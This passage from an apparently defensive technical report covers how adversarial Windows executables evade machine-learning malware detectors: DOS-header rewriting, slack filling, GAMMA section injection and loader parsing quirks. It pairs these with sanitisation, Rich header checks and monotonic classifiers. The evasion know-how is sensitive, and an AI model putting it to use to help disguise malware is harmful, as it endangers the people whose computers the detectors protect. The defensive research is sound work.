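Addresses in memory follow a similar rule. Microsoft requires sections to be adjacent and in ascending order, so each section's address is the previous section's address plus its virtual size, rounded up to a multiple of SectionAlignment. If the example's .text section starts at 0x1000, .data has to start at 0xA000 and .rsrc at 0xB000. The program then takes up 0xC000 bytes of memory, which is the correct value for the SizeOfImage field.

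An attacker has to keep the memory layout correct or the program won't load, but has less reason to update SizeOfCode, which should equal the total size of the code sections (0x8E00 in the example). A tool that adds a code section without updating this field leaves a mismatch.

Two of the attacks from the first section pass all these checks, so the defender needs other evidence for both. Rewriting the DOS header and stub changes none of the sizes, and enlarging the DOS header changes them but keeps them consistent with each other.

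### Rewriting the DOS header and stub

An attacker can overwrite 234 bytes before the example's PE header, and 176 of them come after the pointer. In a program from Microsoft's linker, the default stub takes up bytes 64 to 127, and the rest of the 176 bytes usually contain the Rich header.

The Rich header is an undocumented record of the tools that built the program. *Rich Headers* (Poslušný and Kálnai, 2020), a study from the security company ESET, reports that Microsoft's linker has added it to every native program since a 1997 version of Visual Studio. Native programs consist of processor instructions, unlike those written for Microsoft's .NET platform. Each eight-byte entry gives a tool, its build number and how many times it was used. Another 24 bytes mark the start and end, so the example's 112 bytes have room for eleven entries.

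Analysts first used this record to group related malware. *Finding the Needle* (Webster, Kolosnjaji and colleagues, 2017) did so with 964,816 samples. The record can also reveal tampering. Its last four bytes are the key that the linker uses to scramble the entries, and this key is a checksum of the DOS header, the stub and the unscrambled entries. A checker can therefore unscramble the entries, recalculate the checksum and compare it with the key.

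The evidence depends on how much the attacker overwrites. An early version of the attack, which Demetrio and colleagues describe, changes only the 58 bytes between MZ and the pointer. The Rich header survives, but its key no longer matches the changed bytes. Their newer version overwrites everything up to the PE header, including the Rich header, so the evidence is a missing Rich header in a program that otherwise looks like the output of Microsoft's linker.

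Poslušný and Kálnai measured these anomalies, and two others in the Rich header's entries, in about a million malicious native programs and 120,000 harmless ones.

| Anomaly | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| No Rich header, leaving out other compilers | 16.70% | 1.50% |
| Key does not match the checksum | 9.06% | 0.95% |
| Same tool and build listed twice | 1.19% | 0% |
| Resource tool's count is not 1 | 4.12% | 0.01% |

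A wrong key is more than nine times as common in malware as in harmless software, but it is weak evidence on its own. If 100 of 10,000 files on a company's computers were malicious, the check would flag about nine malicious files and 94 harmless ones at ESET's rates. The last two anomalies are rarer in malware but almost never occur in harmless software, so they would cause far fewer false alarms.

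These percentages don't measure how well the checks detect adversarial executables. ESET's collection was general malware, and Poslušný and Kálnai associate such anomalies mainly with packers, which compress or disguise a program. If an attacker changes the DOS header of a file with a valid Rich header and leaves the key unchanged, the check will almost always detect the change.

An attacker who knows about the key can recalculate it, since the calculation uses only addition and bit rotation. Different contents can also produce the same key. Poslušný and Kálnai found two files that listed the same tools, one with a count of 9 and the other with 41. Their keys were identical because the count sets how far the bits rotate, and the two counts differ by 32, which is a full rotation of a 32-bit number. The key can therefore reveal careless editing, but it does not protect the DOS header as a digital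 signature would.

Resetting the area works even against a careful attacker. The sanitiser keeps MZ and the pointer, writes the standard DOS header and stub over bytes 2 to 59 and 64 to 127, and fills bytes 128 to 239 with zeros. All versions of the example that differ only in those 234 bytes then produce the same sanitised copy, which is the condition for exact protection.

The sanitiser has to do this to every file, including those with a valid Rich header. If it kept valid ones, the copy of the original example would contain a Rich header that the copy of the rewritten version lacked. Exact protection therefore means that the detector loses the record of the build tools in ordinary programs too.

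If the PE header starts before byte 128, the standard stub doesn't fit. The sanitiser must either stop writing where the PE header begins or move the header, which it has to do for the next attack anyway.

### Unusual stubs in ordinary software

A defender who prefers flagging could compare the stub with the default text, but the text varies among legitimate programs. Microsoft's format specification gives the message as "This program cannot be run in DOS mode", while its manual page for a linker option, */STUB (MS-DOS Stub File Name)*, has "MS-DOS mode". Apple publishes source code that defines the same default stub, based on definitions from the GNU build tools, so the text doesn't show that Microsoft's linker built the file. The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about software, records another message from the 1990s, "This program must be run under Win32".

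The linker option lets a developer use any valid DOS program as the stub. Some developers included a full DOS version of their software, and Wikipedia's *Portable Executable* gives the Windows 98 Second Edition installer as an example. Such a stub contains ordinary code and text, much like the content an attacker might add.

Such programs are rare today. The Rich header begins directly after the stub, so its position indicates the stub's length. In ESET's collection of harmless files, only 0.06% had the header at an offset other than 0x80. Poslušný and Kálnai identified exceptions including some Windows drivers, with the header at 0x200, an archive tool from PKWARE, at 0x2A8, and ESET's own modules, at 0x100. A list of known stubs could cover many of these cases.

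### Enlarging the DOS header

After an attacker enlarges the example's DOS header by 512 bytes, the formula for SizeOfHeaders still holds: 752 + 4 + 20 + 224 + 120 = 1,120, which rounds up to 1,536 (0x600).

The Rich header's position may not reveal this change, since Demetrio and colleagues insert the new bytes directly before the PE header. The Rich header's length is more useful. A file with *k* entries should have its PE header at about

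128 + 24 + 8k.

With eleven entries, this gives 240, or 0xF0. A PE header at 0x2F0 would need 75 entries, but the complete Rich headers that Poslušný and Kálnai print have between two and fourteen. The checker can measure the unexplained space after an intact Rich header, but if the attacker has overwritten the Rich header, the only evidence is the PE header's unusual position.

The sanitiser can rebuild both versions in the same standard layout, although it can't reliably restore the PE header's original position. It first writes the standard 128-byte DOS header and stub and sets the PE header pointer to 0x80. It then copies the PE header, optional header and section table there and recalculates SizeOfHeaders. Finally, it copies the sections' data one after another and writes their new positions into the section table.

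| | Original | Enlarged | Rebuilt from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE header | 0xF0 | 0x2F0 | 0x80 |
| End of section table | 608 | 1,120 | 496 |
| SizeOfHeaders | 0x400 | 0x600 | 0x200 |
| .text | 0x400 | 0x600 | 0x200 |
| .data | 0x9200 | 0x9400 | 0x9000 |
| .rsrc | 0x9800 | 0x9A00 | 0x9600 |
| End of file | 43,008 | 43,520 | 42,496 |

Rebuilding the file also removes gaps between sections, which neutralises the shifting attack. Demetrio and colleagues mention a variation that shuffles the sections' data within the file. The sanitiser undoes this too if it writes the sections in the order of the section table.

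The sanitiser doesn't need to change any code, because code refers to memory addresses, which stay the same. It must correct the few other fields that contain file positions. One is the directory entry for the certificate table, which the sanitiser clears if it has removed the signature. The debug directory, which describes debugging data, also contains such fields.

Rebuilding a file is still riskier than overwriting bytes in place, because one misread field can put a whole section in the wrong position. In CrowdStrike's failed test with LIEF, the library wrote files that it could not read afterwards. A cautious sanitiser would parse each rebuilt copy again and compare the sections' contents with the original.

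The memory layout limits how far an attacker can enlarge the DOS header. The loader maps the headers below the first section, which starts at 0x1000 in the example, so all the headers have to fit into 4,096 bytes unless the attacker also moves the sections in memory and repairs every reference to them.

### Date, checksum and linker version

A false date is hard to prove. Microsoft defines the date field as the number of seconds since 1970 and states that zero and 0xFFFFFFFF do not represent real dates. Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same file, don't store an ordinary date in this field, so its value may look like a date decades in the future.

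PE files also store dates outside the main date field, for instance in the debug directory. If an attacker changes only the main date, it may disagree with the others. The defender would need to know how often these dates disagree in ordinary software before flagging a file for it. Setting every date to the same constant removes the need for this comparison, but the detector can then no longer learn from genuine dates.

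The checksum gives a clearer result. Most programs can leave it at zero, as Infosec Institute notes, but a non-zero value should match the file. A mismatch shows that something changed after the linker wrote the value, as happens when an attacker appends data or edits a header without recalculating the checksum. It doesn't show what changed or whether the change was malicious. An attacker can also avoid a mismatch by recalculating the checksum or setting it to zero. The sanitiser can make the field identical in all these cases by writing zero itself.

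The linker version appears in both the optional header and the Rich header, and the two should match. For example, if the Rich header has an entry for linker version 8.00, the optional header should contain 8.0. Some packers leave a recognisable mismatch. According to Poslušný and Kálnai, Armadillo changes the version in the optional header to 83.82 but doesn't alter the Rich header.

An unusual linker version isn't enough by itself to show that a header was altered. Mertens (2026), in *Some Malicious PE Stats*, counted linker versions in 690,689 valid PE files from a public malware archive. The most common was 48.0, found in 102,307 files, and 80.0 was also in the top ten. A rule that accepted only the familiar version numbers of Microsoft's C++ tools would flag every file with either version. The count covers only malware, so it doesn't show how common these versions are in harmless programs.

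Two further checks compare the Rich header's entries with the rest of the file. One entry counts imported functions, and its count is normally close to the number in the import table. Another entry should be present whenever the program has resources such as icons. If an attacker or a packer replaces the Rich header with one from a different program, these entries may no longer match the file.

### Measuring and clearing slack space

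A section's slack is the part of its data in the file that lies beyond its virtual size:

slack = SizeOfRawData − VirtualSize, or zero if the result is negative.

The sanitiser can overwrite all 656 bytes of slack in the example with zeros, which removes anything an attacker wrote there. This does little harm to ordinary files because their slack is already zeros, whereas cutting overlays removes real content from many installers.

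The 416 bytes of filler after the example's section table need the same treatment, but in some older programs this area contains a table of library addresses that Windows calculated in advance. The sanitiser should therefore check whether any data directory points there before it clears the bytes.

In *Not All Malware are Born Equally*, Mummaneni, Aryal and colleagues (2024) measured how much slack real malware contains. They collected 13,971 recent samples from VirusTotal, an online malware-scanning service, and kept the 8,107 that MalConv detected. They calculated the slack with the formula above and filled all of it with bytes chosen to lower MalConv's score. The table combines some of their size ranges and shows results for the more effective of their two methods of choosing bytes.

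| Slack in the file (bytes) | Files | Evaded MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,492 | 0 |
| 1–1,000 | 1,138 | 274 (24%) |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,101 | 394 (36%) |
| 2,001–10,000 | 1,101 | 311 (28%) |
| More than 10,000 | 275 | 267 (97%) |

More than half of the files had no slack, and 83% had 2,000 bytes or less. Using slack alone, 1,246 files (15%) evaded MalConv. Appending 1,024 bytes to the end of the file instead gave an evasion rate of 43%, and using both raised it only to 45%. Clearing slack therefore helps a defender more if they already remove overlays.

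Slack also varied by type of malware. About 57% of the viruses had some, compared with about 14% of the adware. It was most common in the .text section (3,031 files), followed by .rsrc (2,477).

Surprisingly many files have no slack. Code rarely fills an exact multiple of 512 bytes, so most sections should have some padding. This is probably because some build tools and packers round the virtual size up to whole memory pages. If the example's .text section had a virtual size of 0x9000 instead of 0x8C50, the formula would give 36,352 − 36,864 = −512, and therefore no slack, even though the section's data would still end with the same 432 zeros.

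The sanitiser also can't use the formula to clear the padding in files like this, because the section table counts those bytes as part of the section. An attacker can hide slack from the check in the same way by raising the virtual size. The checker could instead look for long runs of zeros at the ends of sections, but it would find none once an attacker had overwritten them.

The files with the most slack are suspicious for a different reason. Rounding can add at most FileAlignment − 1 bytes to a section, so

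slack in one section < FileAlignment.

The example passes because its three sections have 432, 96 and 128 bytes of slack, all below the 512-byte alignment. At that alignment, a file would need at least 20 sections to have more than 10,000 bytes of slack through rounding alone. Mummaneni and colleagues found viruses with 50,000 to 75,000 bytes of slack. Either these files use a much larger alignment, or something other than rounding set their section sizes.

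They also report trojans with more than three billion bytes of slack. Microsoft limits even 64-bit programs to two gigabytes, so the section table most likely contains a false size. A sanitiser that used such a value would try to write zeros far beyond the end of the file. It has to limit each section to the bytes present in the file and should flag the false size.

Checking slack for non-zero bytes before clearing it can provide further evidence, as in the scanner that Quiring and colleagues built. To choose between flagging and clearing, a defender needs to know how often harmless programs have non-zero slack. Mummaneni and colleagues did not measure this. They studied only malware, and measured how much slack it had, not what the slack contained before the attack.

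### Other compilers, packers and protected software

Many programs have no Rich header because Microsoft's linker didn't build them. The GNU, Delphi, Go and Rust tools, for example, do not write one. Mertens found a Rich header in 371,103 of the 690,689 malicious files, or 54%, compared with 73% in ESET's malicious collection. Part of the difference is probably that ESET left out .NET programs. A checker should therefore look for signs of another compiler before treating a missing Rich header as evidence of tampering.

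Packers and protectors are a harder problem because both harmless and malicious programs use them. A protector rewrites a program to make it difficult to analyse or copy. Poslušný and Kálnai found that three commercial protectors, Enigma Protector, Themida and VMProtect, keep the original program's Rich header while changing almost everything else. The header's record of imported functions may then not match the new import table, even though the publisher protected the program for legitimate reasons. Poslušný and Kálnai recommend sending files with such anomalies to an analyst rather than treating the anomalies as proof of malware.

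A file with a plausible header can still be malicious. Some malware packers have copied the Rich header from Windows Explorer. A component of the 2018 malware Olympic Destroyer contained a complete Rich header from a tool that analysts had linked to a different group, Lazarus. Many analysts believe Olympic Destroyer's makers copied the header to shift the blame.

Resetting can also destroy evidence when the malicious part is in the area that the sanitiser overwrites. *The Forgotten Stub* (Mandal, Aryal and Mahoney, 2026) describes a way to hide hand-written malware in the DOS header. According to the paper, malware analysis generally ignores this part of the file. Windows doesn't run the DOS stub, so some other part of the program has to start code hidden there. A reset would remove the hidden code but leave that other part, which might not be enough for the detector to classify the program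 as malware.

The antivirus product can avoid this loss by separately examining the bytes that precede the PE header before it resets them in the copy. Most programs have a standard stub and a Rich header with a known structure, so a simple comparison can clear them. The product can then search these bytes in the remaining files for processor instructions. If it finds any, it can run the original file, with its stub intact, in an isolated environment.

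## Extra sections: counting them, recognising them and why they are hard to remove

A sanitiser can reset headers and filler because the file format shows which bytes a program doesn't need to run. Added sections are harder to sanitise because the loader maps them into memory just as it does the program's own sections.

### What an added section changes

To add a section with 4,096 bytes of data to the example program, an attacker writes a 40-byte entry after the last one in the section table and puts the data at the end of the file. The attacker must then increase the section count by one. They must also increase SizeOfImage, the amount of memory the program takes up, by 0x1000, or Windows will not load the program.

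| | Original | One section added | Ten sections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section count | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| End of section table | 608 | 648 | 1,008 |
| SizeOfHeaders | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| End of last section's data | 43,008 | 47,104 | 83,968 |
| SizeOfImage | 0xC000 | 0xD000 | 0x16000 |

Ten new entries leave 16 bytes of filler after the table. An eleventh entry would end at byte 1,048, so SizeOfHeaders would have to rise to 1,536 and every section's data would start 512 bytes later.

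The new values are consistent with each other, so the headers pass the size checks. Clearing the filler doesn't remove the new entries, because the higher section count makes them part of the table. Cutting the overlay doesn't remove the new data either, because that data now belongs to a section.

### How GAMMA chooses what to inject

The best-known attack of this kind is GAMMA (Genetic Adversarial Machine learning Malware Attack), which Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) presented in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*. The attacker needs only the detector's outputs for submitted files, not knowledge of how it works.

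Earlier attacks of this type applied random changes and needed many queries. GAMMA instead starts with material that the detector probably associates with harmless software. For their experiments, Demetrio and colleagues took 75 .rdata sections, which hold read-only constants, from harmless programs. Together these came to at most 2.5 MB. A candidate attack is a list of 75 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the fraction of one section to inject.

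The attack looks for the list *s* that minimises

F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₇₅s₇₅).

Here *f* is the detector's malware score, *x* ⊕ *s* is the malware with the chosen content added, and *c*ᵢ is the size of the *i*-th harvested section. The second term therefore penalises the number of added bytes, with weight λ. The penalty pushes most of the 75 numbers to zero, so the result tends to use content from only a few sections.

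The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with ten random lists and asks the detector to score the file that each one produces. It keeps the best ten found so far, makes new lists by joining the first part of one to the last part of another, and changes a few numbers at random. It repeats these steps until the results stop improving or it runs out of queries, of which it has at most 510. If the detector returns only a verdict, the algorithm counts "harmless" as a score of zero and "malicious" as infinity. It then keeps only versions that evade the detector and tries to make them smaller.

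Demetrio and colleagues attacked 500 malware samples. The table gives the results for section injection with 500 queries per sample. A lower detection rate means a more successful attack.

| Penalty weight λ | EMBER tree model: detected | Added | MalConv: detected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| 10⁻⁶ | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| 10⁻³ | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

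Without an attack, the EMBER model detected 95% of malware and MalConv 69%, both with false positive rates just under 4%. With the lowest penalty, the EMBER model detected 28% when the content was appended to the end of the file, twice as much as when it was injected as new sections. Demetrio and colleagues attribute the difference to the entries that section injection adds to the section table, which change further measurements.

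They also submitted 200 of the samples to VirusTotal, which ran about 70 antivirus engines. An average of 46.6 engines detected the original files and 34.5 detected the versions with injected sections, even though the attack had been optimised only against the EMBER model. Adding 50 KB of random bytes instead reduced the average to 40.8. The effect varied widely between products. One product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while another's fell only from 83.5% to 73%.

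Newer results are more mixed than these from 2020. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) ran GAMMA with 5 to 50 injected sections, along with two attacks on other parts of the file, against detectors from a group of 30. They then tested the altered files on all 30. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the detection rate over attacks of increasing size. The EMBER tree model came first with 0.80, while MalConv scored 0.18. The EMBER score is compatible with the 14% from 2020 because it covers weak attacks as well as strong ones, and the harvested sections came from different programs.

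A network called BBDnn came second with 0.79. It reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that many injected sections lie beyond that point. This protection is limited, because the network cannot detect malicious code there either.

### Counting sections

A file that goes from 3 sections to 13 is easy to notice. Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with no limit on added content can stand out by file size or section count alone. GAMMA's penalty only partly addresses this because it depends on the number of bytes, not the number of sections. An attack can therefore add many small sections while barely increasing the penalty.

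A successful attack doesn't need many extra sections, though. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), injecting two sections changed the verdict on 39.0% of malicious files from "malicious" to "harmless", while adding two imported functions instead did so for only 2.9%. Two extra sections would bring the example file from three to five, which is unremarkable. An attacker can also put all the harvested content into one large section, which raises the count only to four.

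Harmless programs can also have many sections. Those built with the GNU tools often have more than ten if the developer has left debugging information in the file, because each kind of debugging data gets its own section. Neither Demetrio and colleagues nor *EXE-Bench* reports how many sections harmless programs usually have, so a defender would need to base any limit on the software their organisation uses, as with the overlay share. Alternatively, a classifier can learn how much weight to give the count, as a later part of this report describes.

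### Copied content, names and permissions

A scanner can look for copied content by comparing a file's sections with each other, as PEberus does, or with a database of sections from known harmless programs. Comparing hashes of whole sections will often fail against GAMMA, since a section cut to 40% of its length has a different hash, so the scanner has to compare smaller blocks. Small blocks also match between harmless programs that include the same library, so a long match with an unrelated program is better evidence of injection than a few shared blocks.

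A copied .rdata section may also contain remnants of the program it came from, such as the name of that program's debugging file. The section may make the malware easier to detect. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware* (2025) found that injecting 10 or 20 sections lowered detection or left it about the same, but detection rose again with 30 or 50. One harmless program in the larger sets always set off a rule that matches strings typical of malware.

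Attackers can also generate new sections instead of copying existing ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes Pesidious, a tool that uses a neural network to create sections resembling those of harmless programs. A database of known sections would not contain the generated sections.

Section names are weaker evidence. An attack that adds several sections called .rdata leaves an obvious repetition, because a linker normally combines pieces with the same name and permissions. Pieces with different permissions can stay separate, so benign programs occasionally repeat a name too. Unfamiliar names are another sign, but they are also common in packed programs, such as those made with UPX, which creates sections called UPX0 and UPX1. An attacker can avoid both signs by choosing an ordinary name that the program doesn't already use. A sanitiser that resets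 section names should check for repetitions first.

Section permissions are little help in detecting GAMMA, because it adds ordinary, non-executable data sections. A section that is both writable and executable is more suspicious, but packers often need one to unpack code into and run. Treating signs of packing as evidence of malware therefore causes false alarms. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 harmless programs with UPX, both detectors' scores moved towards "malicious".

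### Sections that nothing refers to

The program has no use for an injected section, so normally nothing in the file refers to it. To check this, a defender can search four places for addresses inside each section:

- the entry point, which is the address of the first instruction
- the data directories
- the relocation table, which lists the places where the program stores full memory addresses, so that Windows can correct them if it loads the program somewhere else
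- the instructions in the code

In the example, the entry point is in .text, the resource directory points to .rsrc, and instructions in .text refer to variables in .data. The added section occupies addresses 0xC000 to 0xCFFF, counted from the start of the program in memory. If the program is built to load at 0x400000, a stored address pointing into the section must lie between 0x40C000 and 0x40CFFF. If the scanner finds no such address in any of the four places, the section is probably unused.

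The debugging sections of programs built with the GNU tools also fail this test, because debuggers find them by name. Many older programs have no relocation table, so the scanner relies more on addresses it finds in the code. That is the least reliable of the four sources, since packed programs keep most of their instructions compressed or encrypted until they run. An attacker can also add a reference that the program never uses.

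### Why a missing reference is not proof

A program can calculate an address while it runs. For instance, it might add its starting address to a number it decrypts from .data and get 0x40C000. The result would not appear anywhere in the file, so the scanner would report the section as unused even though the program needs it.

Better analysis can resolve many such calculations, but no method can resolve all of them. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever read a certain section. Take any program *Q* that doesn't use the section, and build a new program that runs *Q* and then reads one byte of the section. The new program reads the section if and only if *Q* finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

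The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out a useful tool for simpler programs. Such a tool can leave a section in place whenever it can't determine whether the program needs it. It will then never delete anything the program needs, but an attacker can protect an injected section by adding one calculation that the tool can't resolve.

Running the program can't prove that a section is unused either. If the program reads the section during a test, the section is clearly in use, but a program that doesn't read it then may still read it on another date or another computer.

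In *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that identifying injected sections takes a deep analysis of the program's instructions or a test run, and that both are too slow for users' own computers. They copied sections from Windows files into recent malware until each sample had ten. One of five commercial engines then detected 14% of the samples, down from 73%. Removing overlays, header information and filler beforehand did not raise the rate, which was 13.5%.

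### Deleting, blanking and scoring separately

Deleting a section from the file that the user runs is the riskiest response, because the program may crash if it needs the section. Windows also requires sections to be adjacent in memory, so a sanitiser that deleted .data from the example would have to raise the virtual size of .text to 0xA000 to close the gap before .rsrc.

Deleting sections only from the detector's copy avoids both problems. The sanitiser then has to treat the original and modified files in the same way, but doesn't have to prove that a section is unused. If it removes every section without a visible reference and rebuilds the headers, it gives exact protection against attackers who add only unreferenced sections. However, malware can keep its malicious code in a section that it finds through a calculated address. The sanitiser would delete that section, and the detector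 would never receive the code.

Blanking, a milder option, overwrites the section's data with zeros but keeps its entry. This removes the harmless strings, but the example would still have four sections instead of three. If zeros made up 30% of the original file, they would make up 36% of the blanked one. A detector that uses the section count or the proportion of zeros could still react to the addition.

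Another approach is to leave the sections in place and score each one separately. A graph-based model described later does this in a more elaborate form. As with overlays, the detector should then use the highest score, because an attacker can lower the average by adding harmless content.

However, using the highest score gives programs with many sections more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless section had an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the false positive rate would be about 3% for a program with three sections and 12% for one with thirteen. The method also misses malware whose sections look suspicious only in combination.

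### Models that additions cannot persuade

Taking the highest score is a simple case of a monotonic model, in which adding content can raise the malware score but never lower it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed such models for malware detection in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. If *x* and *x*′ are lists of measurements, and every measurement in *x*′ is at least as large as its counterpart in *x*, then a monotonic model *f* satisfies

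f(x) ≤ f(x′).

This protects the detector only if the attacker can't easily reduce the measurements. Incer and colleagues therefore kept 8 of 13 groups of measurements from an earlier detector. They kept imported functions because an attacker can easily add one but has to rewrite the malware to remove one it needs. A trusted company's signature is easy to remove but hard to get, so the model records the absence of each trusted signature, and removing one raises the measurement. Incer and colleagues dropped most header values, which an attacker can raise or lower.

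Incer and colleagues trained the model on scans from a collection of 1.1 million programs and tested it on programs scanned after the training period. It detected 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary model using all the measurements detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The difference of about 13 percentage points includes the effects of both dropping measurements and imposing the monotonic rule. Many of the remaining measurements came from running the programs, so the difference could be larger or smaller for a purely static detector.

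How much accuracy monotonic models lose also depends on how hard the data are to classify. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic models reached an average accuracy of 99% on a small collection of PDF documents.

A defender can recover much of the loss by running both models and flagging a file if either one does. One combination detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic model alone detected 56%, and additions cannot hide those files, though they can still hide the other 17%.

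Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, include the number of sections among 40 measurements that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code. If a monotonic model uses this number, injecting sections can only make the file look more suspicious. The share of each byte value is unsuitable for such a model because adding other bytes reduces it. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic model with suitably transformed measurements. The proof constructs these measurements from the resistant detector's scores, so it doesn't help a defender who doesn't already have such a detector.

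The guarantee applies only if the attack doesn't lower any of the existing measurements. Abusnaina and colleagues trained a monotonic model on a subset of the EMBER features. At a false positive rate of 1%, injected sections reduced its detection rate from 33.7% to 17.8%. They explain that adding the sections overwrote some unused bytes, which lowered some of the measurements. When they first removed overlays, header information and filler from the files, the detection rate fell only from 27.9% to 26.7%. Removing this content therefore made the model more robust to injected sections, although its detection rate before the injection was lower.

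Recent work has concentrated on reducing the loss of accuracy. The simplest way to make a neural network monotonic is to allow no negative weights. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried relaxing this restriction to regain accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector for Android apps that restricts only the last layer. Earlier layers turn each feature of an app into 200 numbers, and the detector keeps the highest value in each position across all features. An added feature can raise these values but not lower them, and the last layer has no negative weights, so adding features cannot lower the malware score. MalConv also keeps only the highest values, but its last layers can treat a high value as evidence that a file is harmless.

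Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

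None of their five attacks got a detected app past any of the monotonic models. The strongest attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model, evaded nearly all the ordinary models more than 95% of the time.

MalSets still loses a fifth of its score because a monotonic model can't use evidence that an app is harmless. The result also may not carry over directly to Windows. The Android features in the test are all items an app either has or lacks, such as permissions. A PE file has a similar list of imported functions, but Windows detectors also use header values and byte statistics, which an attacker can lower.

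## When the sanitiser and Windows read the same file differently

Cutting overlays, clearing slack and searching for unused sections all require the sanitiser to find the same sections as Windows. Following the format's specification doesn't guarantee this, and Microsoft warns that the specification may be incomplete. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) points out that the specification requires sections to be in ascending order in memory but has no rule for files that break this requirement. It also gives a default for SectionAlignment without specifying what Windows should do with a smaller value. Parser developers have to fill such gaps themselves, and Microsoft has filled some of them differently in different versions of Windows.

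### Four disagreements about the same bytes

Suppose the example's section table gives the position of .rsrc as 39,100, which isn't a multiple of FileAlignment, instead of 38,912. Windows rounds down to a multiple of 512 here, so it still uses 38,912 and loads the section as before. If a parser uses 39,100 as written, it places the end of the section at 43,196 instead of 43,008, and a sanitiser that relies on this parser keeps up to 188 bytes of an attacker's overlay. If the sanitiser also rebuilds the file, it starts copying the section 188 bytes too late. The copy then lacks live content (bytes that the running program can use), and everything after the missing part is in the wrong place.

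A section's size in the file can exceed its virtual size by far more than rounding explains. For example, a section might have 20,480 bytes in the file and a virtual size of 512. Windows sets aside one 4,096-byte page of memory for it, so the last 16,384 bytes never reach memory. The other 3,584 bytes beyond the virtual size fit into the page, and the program may use them. The formula for slack counts both groups. A sanitiser that clears all 19,968 bytes destroys any code the program keeps in those 3,584, while one that goes by the size in the file keeps everything an attacker has added. A virtual size of zero is more dangerous, because the formula then counts the entire section as slack and the sanitiser would overwrite all of it. Windows uses the size in the file in that case, so it would still load the section.

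Two entries in the section table can also refer to the same bytes. In the example, the slack of .data runs from byte 38,816 to 38,911. If a fourth entry describes a section from 38,400 to 38,911, those 96 bytes are slack for .data but content in use for the new section. The sanitiser must therefore mark every byte that at least one entry uses and clear only the rest. An attacker can then protect content by adding an entry that covers it, although the sanitiser should flag the extra entry.

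A check for overlaps can also cause false alarms. The project page for MalX Labs' *IOCX*, an open-source PE analysis tool, includes sample output that reports a .bss section as overlapping the headers. The section's position and size in the file are both zero, so it can't overlap anything.

The sanitiser and Windows differ most on files whose SectionAlignment is smaller than a memory page. Secret Club's *Abusing undocumented features to spoof PE section headers* (2023) shows that the Windows kernel ignores the section table in these files and maps the whole file as one block, up to the length given in SizeOfImage. Every position in memory then matches a position in the file, and the program can change and run any part of the block, whatever permissions the section table lists.

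In such a file, Windows loads the overlay with the rest of the file, so a sanitiser that cuts at the end of the last section may delete code that the program runs. The file may also have no sections. The overlay formula then has nothing to add up, and a sanitiser that treats the result as zero deletes the whole program. Windows doesn't map anything beyond SizeOfImage (rounded up to a whole page), so the sanitiser can cut there without losing mapped content. But an attacker can raise SizeOfImage to keep appended bytes, so this cut can miss them.

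Secret Club confirmed the behaviour on Windows versions from Vista to 10 but expected it to have little practical use, reasoning that it wouldn't mislead modern disassemblers, which turn a program's bytes back into readable instructions. But Nisi and colleagues had already used a low-alignment file to hide chosen parts of a program's code from one of these, radare2, a widely used analysis framework.

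### Modelling three versions of Windows

To find such disagreements systematically, Nisi and colleagues built formal models of the loaders in Windows XP, 7 and 10 (version 1909). They decompiled the relevant parts of Windows, looked for every point where loading can fail, and worked out which values in the file cause the failure. Each model has 269 statements on average, including 78 conditions that every valid file must meet.

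A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then compare two models. If *A* and *B* stand for the conditions of two loaders, the solver looks for a file that satisfies

A and not B.

Any solution is a file that the first loader accepts and the second rejects. If no solution exists in either direction, the models accept the same files. However, the solver can follow repeated steps, such as checking each section in turn, only up to a fixed number of times, so the models could still differ on files that need more repetitions.

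To test the models, Nisi and colleagues generated 172 unusual files that the models classed as valid, and all of them ran on the matching version of Windows. They also collected 2,543 real PE files from Chocolatey, a public repository of Windows software. The models rejected 632 of these for Windows XP, 261 for Windows 7 and 86 for Windows 10. Every rejected file failed to run on the version it was rejected for, and all the others loaded. Most of the failures had ordinary causes, such as requiring a newer Windows.

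The comparison found five conditions that the three versions treat differently.

| Condition in the file | XP | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred memory address is zero | Loads | Rejects | Loads |
| SizeOfHeaders ends less than 93 bytes after the PE header's position | Loads | Rejects | Rejects |
| Address corrections meant for other processors | Loads | Loads | Rejects |
| First instruction lies within the headers | Loads | Rejects | Rejects |
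| SizeOfImage is smaller than the end of the section table | Loads | Rejects | Loads |

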